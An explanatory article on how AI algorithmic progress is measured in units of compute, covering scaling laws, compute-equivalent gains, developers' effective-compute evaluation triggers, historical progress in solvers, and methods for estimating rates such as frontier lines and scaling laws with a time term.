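# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI and its equivalent in compute

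## What does it mean to measure better algorithms in units of compute?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. Developers improve their systems partly by using more computation for training and partly by finding better ways to use it, such as a new model architecture or cleaner training text. Computation is easy to measure, but better methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the computation they save. A method that reaches the same result with a fifth of the computation is a fivefold gain.

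Algorithmic progress in this sense includes better data as well as better models, so some writers prefer broader names, such as "software progress" or "compute efficiency gains". Both terms appear in *AI software progress*, a web page where the research group Epoch AI collects its work on the subject.

### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers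 in the computer's decimal-like format. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

For the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a short rule gives this total. Each token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about 4 more when the training software works out how each parameter should change. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

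C ≈ 6ND

A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP.

Researchers score the model's predictions by its loss, the average error on text held back from training. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to 1. Perplexity rescales the loss L as e^L. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, equivalent to choosing at random among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

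Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the pattern in 2022 with a formula that is now standard, and formulas of this kind go by the name of scaling laws:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, a and b to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the finite amount of data.

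A developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more data, since the product ND cannot exceed C/6. Minimising L under that constraint gives the best attainable loss for each budget:

L = E + K/C^c, with c = ab/(a + b)

K is another constant. If a and b are both 0.3, which is close to the values Hoffmann and colleagues found, c is 0.15 and returns to compute diminish steeply. Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss (the part above E), and halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times as much compute. For example, if E is 1.7 and a model has a loss of 2.0, doubling the compute would lower the loss to 1.97 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 7.2. A change of method that lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.97 is therefore equivalent to doubling the training compute, which is why figures for algorithmic progress can look so large.

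### A gain as a shift of the curve

A chart of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, shows the old method as a rising curve. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, describes a software innovation as shifting that curve to the left. His examples include filtering training data and using rotary embeddings, which encode the position of each token in a text.

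The shift lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute (the horizontal reading) or get more capability from the same compute (the vertical reading). Epoch AI gives a real example of the vertical reading. Gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

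In the formula, a gain of G replaces C with G × C. The same factor then moves the entire curve, so the horizontal and vertical readings describe the same gain. Ho warns that this is too simple. If the new curve is steeper than the old one, the gain grows with the amount of compute, and anyone reporting its size has to specify the scale at which it holds.

The size of the shift has a name, the compute-equivalent gain, which comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their subject was post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and they wanted a common currency for results on unrelated tests. Their calculation has four steps, and it works for any change of method:

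1. Train a model with compute C and without the innovation, and measure its performance p. The training must be optimal, so that C is the least compute that reaches p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and with the innovation, and measure its performance p′.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p′, again with optimal training.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model performs as well as an old-style model with five times the compute, the gain is 5. The size of the gain depends on the old-style method, which is the reference algorithm. Davidson and colleagues point out that the relation between compute and capability differs between families of models, so the same innovation can produce different gains in different families.

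The third step is the hard one, because few developers will train a huge model by an outdated method just to complete a comparison. Instead of running experiments, Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. Each case gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken more than 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is above 20. Such a bound depends on the assumption that both models used their compute about equally well. Davidson and colleagues do not put much confidence in any single estimate, but they think the collection shows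 how large the gain from an enhancement typically is.

Effective compute combines the gain with the budget. It is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. A model trained on 10^24 FLOP with a 5× gain has

5 × 10^24 = 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP,

which means that the reference method would need 5 × 10^24 real FLOP to do as well. The reference has to be part of the statement. If the reference method is itself four times as efficient as some older method, the same training run has 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP against the older one, and nothing about the model has changed.

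### Yearly rates and what does not belong in them

Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as a rate. Some give a yearly factor g, where 3× a year means that a given capability needs a third of the compute it needed twelve months earlier. Others give a halving time, the time in which the required compute falls by half. If the requirement starts at C, it is C/g^(t/12) after t months. Setting that equal to C/2 gives

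halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

At 2× a year, the compute requirement halves every 12 months, at 3× every 7.6 months, and at 10× every 3.6 months. These differences compound, so over three years the requirement falls by a factor of 8 at 2× a year, 27 at 3×, and 1,000 at 10×.

Other trends make AI cheaper or better, and a rate of algorithmic progress should exclude them. Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys. Suppose that in one year a developer doubles its budget, chips deliver 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar, and methods improve by 3×. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4, but only the factor of 3 comes from better algorithms. The dollar cost of training last year's model falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2, so anyone who estimates algorithmic progress from costs without adjusting for better chips will overstate it.

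A falling price for inference, which means running a finished model, is weak evidence of algorithmic progress in training. The price can fall because of better chips, better serving software or lower profit margins. It can also fall because the developer deliberately trained a smaller model for longer, since inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Take a model of the compute-optimal size, with both exponents at 0.3 as before. A developer who halves the number of parameters needs 2.4 times as many training tokens to keep the same loss. Each token then takes half as much compute to process at inference, but training takes 20% more compute.

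### What a single number leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain measures one kind of benefit on one kind of test. Davidson and colleagues stress that a gain of 5 on a benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra pretraining tends to improve performance in most domains, while many enhancements help in only one. They also estimated the one-time cost of extra training and the cost of running the enhanced model, both separately from the gain. Five of their cases show how limited the gain is as a measure on its own.

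| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (a prompt to reason step by step) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent built from a language model | Over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 |
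| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

Toolformer and the verifier have similar lower bounds, but the verifier multiplies the compute needed for each answer by 200. That hardly matters to a researcher who wants to demonstrate a capability once, but it may rule the technique out for a company with millions of users. Neither figure includes the labour of developing an enhancement, which Davidson and colleagues did not estimate.

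Measuring algorithmic progress in units of compute also leaves out training stability. In large training runs, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, which can waste weeks of work. A technique that prevents such failures may be very valuable to a developer, but comparing two runs that both finished will show little or no gain from it.

Wholly new abilities are harder to measure in compute, because the third step of the calculation may have no answer. The old method's loss can never fall below its floor, E, so if a new method lowers the floor and reaches a loss below E, no finite C′ exists. Tool use raises the same difficulty. A model without a calendar or a clock cannot know today's date, however much compute went into its training. Such a gain could be called infinite, which means compute is the wrong unit for measuring it.

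Distillation is another hard case for the definition. It means training a model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. On the horizontal reading, getting nearly the same capability with so much less compute is a gain of thirty times or more.

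The vertical reading gives no such result. If the curve had moved by a factor of thirty, a developer could have used all of BERT's training compute on the new method and obtained a model equal to a BERT with thirty times the compute. Distillation does not allow this, because the student learns from an already trained teacher and seldom gets far past it. It reproduces existing capabilities with less compute but barely advances the frontier. A definition based on fixed capabilities still counts this as algorithmic progress, and the measured amount depends on whether any of the teacher's compute is included in the student's total. A measured rate can therefore accurately predict how soon followers will catch up with a leading model, even if it is a poor guide to how fast the leaders advance.

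### Effective compute in developers' safety policies

Developers of the largest models adopted effective compute to help decide when an improved model is different enough to test again for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. They needed a measure other than raw training compute, which doesn't reflect improvements in method.

OpenAI adopted the shortest interval, committing in December 2023 to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this as stricter than Anthropic's 4× interval. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models at every 6× increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Google estimated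 that 6× corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the rule C ≈ 6ND, because compute grows with the square of model size if parameters and data grow in proportion, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the fullest definition. A K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was at least 4× ahead of the last one assessed in effective compute, or whenever six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capabilities had accumulated. It measured the latter by time because it had no metric for them.

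In the same document, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew by an average of roughly 35× a year between 2018 and 2024. This multiplies 4.2× from more training compute, 2.8× from more efficient algorithms and 3× from post-training enhancements, the last of which is an informal estimate. Without post-training enhancements, the growth is about 11.8× a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 4× in just under seven months. It would grow by OpenAI's interval of 2× in about three and a half months, and by Google's 6× in about nine.

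These rules required more precision than the measurements could provide. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also required a safety buffer of 6× in scaling between a model that passed its tests and a dangerous one. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions.

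All three companies have since dropped the trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and considers a fresh assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to every frontier model it plans to release, and to distilled models whose capability has jumped unexpectedly. It confirmed in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it still uses the earlier document.

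The change probably came because the amount of pretraining was no longer a good guide to when new capabilities would appear. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. Even while Anthropic relied on effective compute, it called the concept fairly new and said that how to measure it was an open research question.

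Some of this idea remains in Anthropic's policy, in the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One test for that threshold is whether the rate of progress doubles, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 3×, for an "effective scaleup" of 9×. At double the rate, one year would bring two 9× scaleups, which multiply to 81×.

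## How fast did algorithms improve in older fields of computing?

Computer scientists measured improvements in algorithms long before anyone trained a large neural network. Sorting is a simple example. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and takes roughly n² steps for n items. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results, which takes about n log₂ n steps. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of n/log₂ n, or about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. Merge sort's compute-equivalent gain over bubble sort therefore depends on the length of the list, and some gains in neural networks depend on scale in a similar way.

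In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had raised performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from a single field, linear programming. Sherry and Thompson (2021) tested the claim on a much broader sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*

### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson used the courses at 20 leading universities to pick 11 branches of computer science, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each branch they chose one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They counted a problem discussed in these textbooks as an "algorithm family" if at least one research paper addressed it. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for later improvements. They ended up with 113 families, which averaged only 1.44 improvements each after the first algorithm.

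An improvement counted only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with n, for example from n² to n log n. The gain at a given problem size is the old number of steps divided by the new one, and over t years

yearly improvement = gain^(1/t) − 1

For 110 of the families, Sherry and Thompson were able to compare these rates with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

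| Problem size (items) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only once problems reach about a trillion items, but few families are close to the median. Just under half barely improved at any size, in some cases because the known algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because someone found a polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of n) for a problem that had taken exponential time. For example, building the search tree that finds items with the fewest comparisons on average went from exponential time to n³ and then to n log n, all in 1971.

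The method ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps counts the same as one that takes n. If newer algorithms tended to have larger constants, the survey would overstate progress. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual step counts for 65% of the families and found almost no difference. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, because the constants in the Coppersmith–Winograd method of 1990 are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented it.

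Other choices lower the estimate. Sherry and Thompson counted a switch from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because no computer could finish a large problem with either. They also left out parallel, memory-saving and approximate methods. A neural network gives approximate answers, so the survey is a poor guide to progress in training one. Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been especially important in machine learning, but they infer this from the size of its datasets.

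### Linear and integer programming solvers

Linear programming finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints. A refinery can use it to decide how much of each crude oil to buy. Mixed-integer programming is much harder because some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to open. Businesses have bought both kinds of software for decades, so researchers can rerun a long series of commercial releases.

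Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, measured the progress of solvers several times. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made linear programming 3,300 times as fast and better machines made it 1,600 times as fast, a combined factor of more than five million. The standard linear programming algorithms hardly improved after 2004.

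Bixby recompiled 12 versions of the integer programming solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, and ran them on identical machines. He gave each version 1,892 real-world models and a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. For each pair of consecutive versions, he averaged the ratios of their solving times, using a geometric mean so that a few enormous speed-ups would not dominate. Multiplying the eleven averages gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000×. Gurobi, another solver, then improved by a further 16.2× between its first release in 2009 and 2012.

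*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show large gains. It also notes that the estimate is conservative, because the early versions hit the time limit more often, which made them look faster than they were.

A direct comparison of the first and last versions gives a much smaller number. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 version with the 2007 one and found a mean speed-up of 67.9×. The time limit probably explains most of the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, and the ratio for an unsolved problem cannot reflect the time it would have needed. Bixby's chain of ratios is not capped in this way, but each ratio comes from a different set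 of problems, so multiplying them assumes that speed-ups on one set carry over to the others.

Koch and colleagues separated hardware from algorithms more carefully for the following period. To measure hardware, they ran solver code that had not changed in twenty years on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The average running time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a speedup of about 20×, but only to 121 seconds when the modern processor's other cores were busy.

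One study measured algorithmic progress by running old and new solvers on the same modern machine. For each problem, it compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new software was about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for integer programs. With hardware improvements included, the total speedups were about 180× and 1,000×.

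| Field and period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Doubling time of algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 3,300× | 1,600× | 16 months |
| Integer, 1991–2007 (Bixby, chained versions) | 29,000× | Held fixed | 13 months |
| Integer, 1991–2007 (Lodi, direct comparison) | 68× | Held fixed | 32 months |
| Linear, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9× | 20× | 6.3 years |
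| Integer, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 50× | 20× | 3.5 years |

The figure of 50× leaves out the problems that only the new solvers could solve, which Koch and colleagues consider the larger achievement. Of 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these. No one knows how long the old software would have taken, so any speed-up assigned to these problems is arbitrary. Koch and colleagues showed this by scoring the same collection in several ways. Counting each failure as a run of exactly the time limit gives a speed-up of 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the limit raises the 24-hour result to 8,125×.

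### Old solvers on new machines, new solvers on old ones

A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested whether twenty years of better software had helped as much as twenty years of better hardware. They ran three old solvers on a 2019 server and three new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

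They also ran each group on machines from its own era. Each cell below gives the average number of problems solved, followed by the number that at least one of the three solvers solved.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53; 87 | 80; 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94; 124 | 191; 198 |

The new software on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for the old software on the new machine. When the best solver was used for each problem, both combinations solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

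The credit is hard to divide between hardware and software because the two together add more than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from 53 solved problems, new hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, but both together add 138. One reason is that developers write software for the machines they have. MapleSat19, which won the field's 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new server but only 77 on the old computer, where both of the other new solvers did better. The results can be used to rank the two sources of progress but not to calculate a yearly rate for either, because they count solved problems instead of measuring progress as a multiple of compute.

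### Why reruns are better evidence than records

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, relied mostly on published results in SAT solving, game playing (including chess engines), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Her estimate is close to what Fichte and colleagues found, but some of her sources illustrate the problems with historical records.

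The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time used to set these records had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better methods. For physics, she had a chart in which better software improved simulations of nuclear fusion as much as better hardware did. The chart came from a report arguing for more funding for such simulations, which gave its writers a reason to choose impressive examples.

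In SAT solving, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which problems are chosen. One researcher collected solving times to illustrate the field's rapid progress, and one problem on his list went from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain, though Grace could not identify the hardware used. She also examined the field's regular competitions, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results and run all entries on the same type of machine. On 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best time fell by an average of 19% a year. Times improved faster on harder problems, by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than a second.

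A rerun tests old and new programs on the same machine, with the same problems and time limit, so that only the software differs. Grace recommended this approach for future work, but it has limits. Fichte and colleagues could not find the source code of one old solver, and another no longer ran on any current system. Old programs that still run cannot use several processor cores or large memories unless someone rewrites them, so part of the measured algorithmic gain comes from adapting software to new hardware. Modern developers have also tuned their solvers on the public benchmark collections, and Koch and colleagues admit that this may exaggerate progress.

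### Steps or a smooth curve

Progress on a single problem comes in what Sherry and Thompson call "large, but infrequent improvements". One of their examples is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method, from 1977, adds up the numbers between every possible start and end point, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, new methods cut this to n² and then n log n steps, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that needs a single pass through the list.

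For a list of a million numbers, the change from n³ to n is a trillion-fold gain. Jayson Lynch compared this with a hardware gain of about 30,000-fold over 30 years, in a talk summarised by the Computing Community Consortium (2024). The trillion-fold gain averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019, but all of it came in the first five years. No more is possible, because any method has to read every number at least once.

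Averaging over many problems smooths out these steps. Grace describes a "relatively smooth curve on the scale of years", and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the steady progress of solvers to aggregation. But even across Bixby's 1,892 models, the gains from one CPLEX release to the next ranged from almost nothing to more than 10×. The largest came in 1998, when the developers set out to add as many ideas as possible from the previous thirty years of theory. A gain in software can therefore come decades after the idea behind it.

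Algorithms and hardware have often improved at similar rates. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers get faster. The early history of integer programming fits this explanation. A leading computer of the 1960s stored its data on tape, so solvers had to follow each line of search to its end, and better search orders had to wait for better machines. The 1998 release fits less well, because researchers had shown in the 1980s that several of the neglected ideas worked on real problems.

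*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the usual rate of improvement in older fields at the equivalent of doubling compute every one to two years, with wide variation. Bixby's figures fall within that range, but most of the others are slower. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family takes about five years to double for problems with a million items, and nearly half of all families would never double. A doubling time of one to two years describes fields that improved unusually fast, and those are also the fields people have measured most often.

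## How is a rate of algorithmic progress estimated?

Rerunning an old AI method means training a neural network again, which costs far more than rerunning an old solver. Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI therefore rely on published records of each model's performance and training compute.

Researchers estimate the rate in four ways. They retrain old and new models to the same performance target and compare the compute used, fit a trend line to the models that reached a given capability with record-low compute, fit a scaling law in which efficiency grows over time, or combine many benchmarks into a capability index and estimate how much of its rise extra compute can explain.

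### Retraining to a fixed target

Retraining is the closest equivalent to rerunning old software. It has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a target score.
2. Train the old model and several newer ones on the same data, and note when each first reaches the target.
3. Count the FLOP that each model used up to that point.
4. Divide the old model's count by the lowest count among the newer models.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their target was the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which means that the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. For each network they calculated

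training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Suppose a network released two years after AlexNet needs one-eighth as many epochs but twice as many FLOP per image. Its gain is 4, or two halvings in two years, so the halving time is 12 months.

The comparison is fair only if every model's training is equally well tuned to reach the target score. Standard training settings aim for the best final accuracy, not for reaching a modest score quickly. With those settings, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's score at epoch 31, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed final accuracy. The measured gain also depends on how long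 the old model trained. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have made the measured gain about a third smaller.

The choice of target matters even more. Epoch AI found that the estimated pace can vary by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little, but they may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a single comparison is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, researchers have to repeat the experiment at many scales. If reaching the target with the old method would be too expensive, they can use that method to train small models, fit a scaling law to the results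 and extrapolate.

### Frontier lines

A frontier line needs no new training. It shows how the lowest compute that has achieved a given capability falls over time:

1. Choose a capability level, such as 50 points on a benchmark.
2. List the models at or above that level that have a known release date and an estimate of training compute.
3. Go through the list in order of release, and keep a model only if it used less compute than every model before it.
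4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the release date. The slope is the rate of progress.

The four invented models below all reach the chosen level, each with less compute than any earlier model needed. Base-2 logarithms make the slope easy to read because each unit is one halving of compute.

| Model | Release date (years after A) | Training compute (FLOP) | Halvings still to go to reach D |
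|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 × 10^24 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 × 10^24 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 × 10^24 | 0 |

With t for the release date and y for the last column, the least-squares slope is

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)² = −4 / 1.25 = −3.2

The compute requirement therefore halves 3.2 times a year, or once every 3.75 months. It falls by a factor of 2^3.2, or about 9.2, each year.

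Without model A, the slope is −2, so the rate falls to 4× a year and the halving time rises to 6 months. Without model D, the slope is −4, the rate is 16× a year and the halving time is 3 months. Dropping B or C changes the rate much less (to 10.8× and 8.8× a year), because the points at the ends of a line affect its slope most.

Dropping a model can also add another to the line. Suppose a fifth model, released between B and C, took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same level. It isn't a record, because B had already reached that level with less, but it would be if B were dropped. Anyone who tests a line by dropping models therefore has to recompute the records each time.

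*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, is an analysis of this kind for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and draws a line for every fifth point on the index. Some of the lines are as fragile as the invented one. The line for 10 points is based on three models and has a slope of 1.85 orders of magnitude a year, or 70×. Depending on which model is dropped, the slope can be as low as 0.06 (1.15×) or as high as 7.0 (ten million times). The line for 15 points is based on six models, and its slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1 when any one of them is dropped.

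The slopes of the lines also have to be combined into one rate. In the MIRI post, a weighted average of the slopes gives about 60× a year, while the median of the same slopes gives 16×.

A frontier line depends on accurate compute estimates. Errors do not cancel out, because the third step favours any model whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave about 200× a year because a couple of estimates were wrong. The line also depends on how efficient the first model was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses frontier lines to check its main method, gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were treated as one month of algorithmic progress, the annual rate would be 5^12, or about 244 million×.

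Frontier lines measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. Distillation can therefore make these lines steeper.

### Scaling laws with a time term

A scaling law with a time term uses all the models in a dataset, not only the record-holders. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues applied it to text prediction in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, following an earlier study of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Besiroglu. They started from the standard scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, and assumed that each parameter and each token of training data becomes more effective at a steady exponential rate:

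N_eff = N × e^(g_N t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates. A model with N parameters performs like an older model with N_eff parameters. Substituting these quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−a g_N t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−b g_D t)

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which equals 6ND × e^((g_N + g_D)t). The two growth rates add up, and

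halving time in years = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The fit estimates how fast each term of the loss shrinks per year (a g_N and b g_D) and how fast it shrinks with more parameters or data (a and b). Dividing the first by the second gives the growth rates g_N and g_D. In the published fit, the parameter term shrinks at a rate of −0.001 a year with an exponent of 0.083, so g_N is about −0.01. The data term shrinks at 0.038 a year with an exponent of 0.030, so g_D is about 1.27. The two growth rates sum to about 1.25, which gives a halving time of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months.

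The result is sensitive to the exponent. Better methods shrink the data term by less than 4% a year, which is equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much data if the exponent is 0.03. If the exponent were 0.05, the top of its 90% interval, the same improvement would be equivalent to using only 2.1 times as much data.

#### Choosing a formula by cross-validation

The researchers had to decide which quantities to let vary. Efficiency could grow for parameters, for data or for both. Each of their three text benchmarks could have its own constants, exponents or rate of progress, and the exponents could change over time. They tried 15 main formulas with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large coefficients, making about 90 combinations.

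They compared the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each language model in the dataset, they fitted the formula to all the others, predicted the loss of the one left out and recorded the squared error. A formula with too many adjustable numbers does badly on this test because it fits chance patterns in the data that do not carry over to the model left out.

The researchers chose a formula in which each benchmark has its own A and B but all three share the same exponents and growth rates. Another formula predicted slightly better, but it gives a separate rate of progress for each benchmark rather than one overall rate. They left out the floor E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data and it made little difference to the halving time.

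In the first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the chosen formula had an average squared error of about 0.049, compared with 0.063 to 0.067 for the same scaling law without a time term, so allowing for progress improved the predictions. A formula that used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data had an error of 0.72. That formula treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens as equal to a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

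#### Bootstrap intervals

The researchers used the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty. They drew models at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. They then refitted the formula and recalculated the halving time. They did this 100 times, and the range of the middle 90 results is a 90% interval. The calculation treats the models as independent, but models from one paper tend to share quirks, so the researchers kept at most three per paper.

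In the bootstrap, resampled datasets that gave a higher rate for parameters tended to give a lower one for data. The combined rate is therefore much more certain than its division between the two.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the uncertainty from which models happen to be in the dataset, and is calculated assuming the formula is correct. For the chosen formula, the 90% interval for the halving time was 3.3 to 11.3 months, but pooling the results from all the formulas widened it to about 2 to 22 months.

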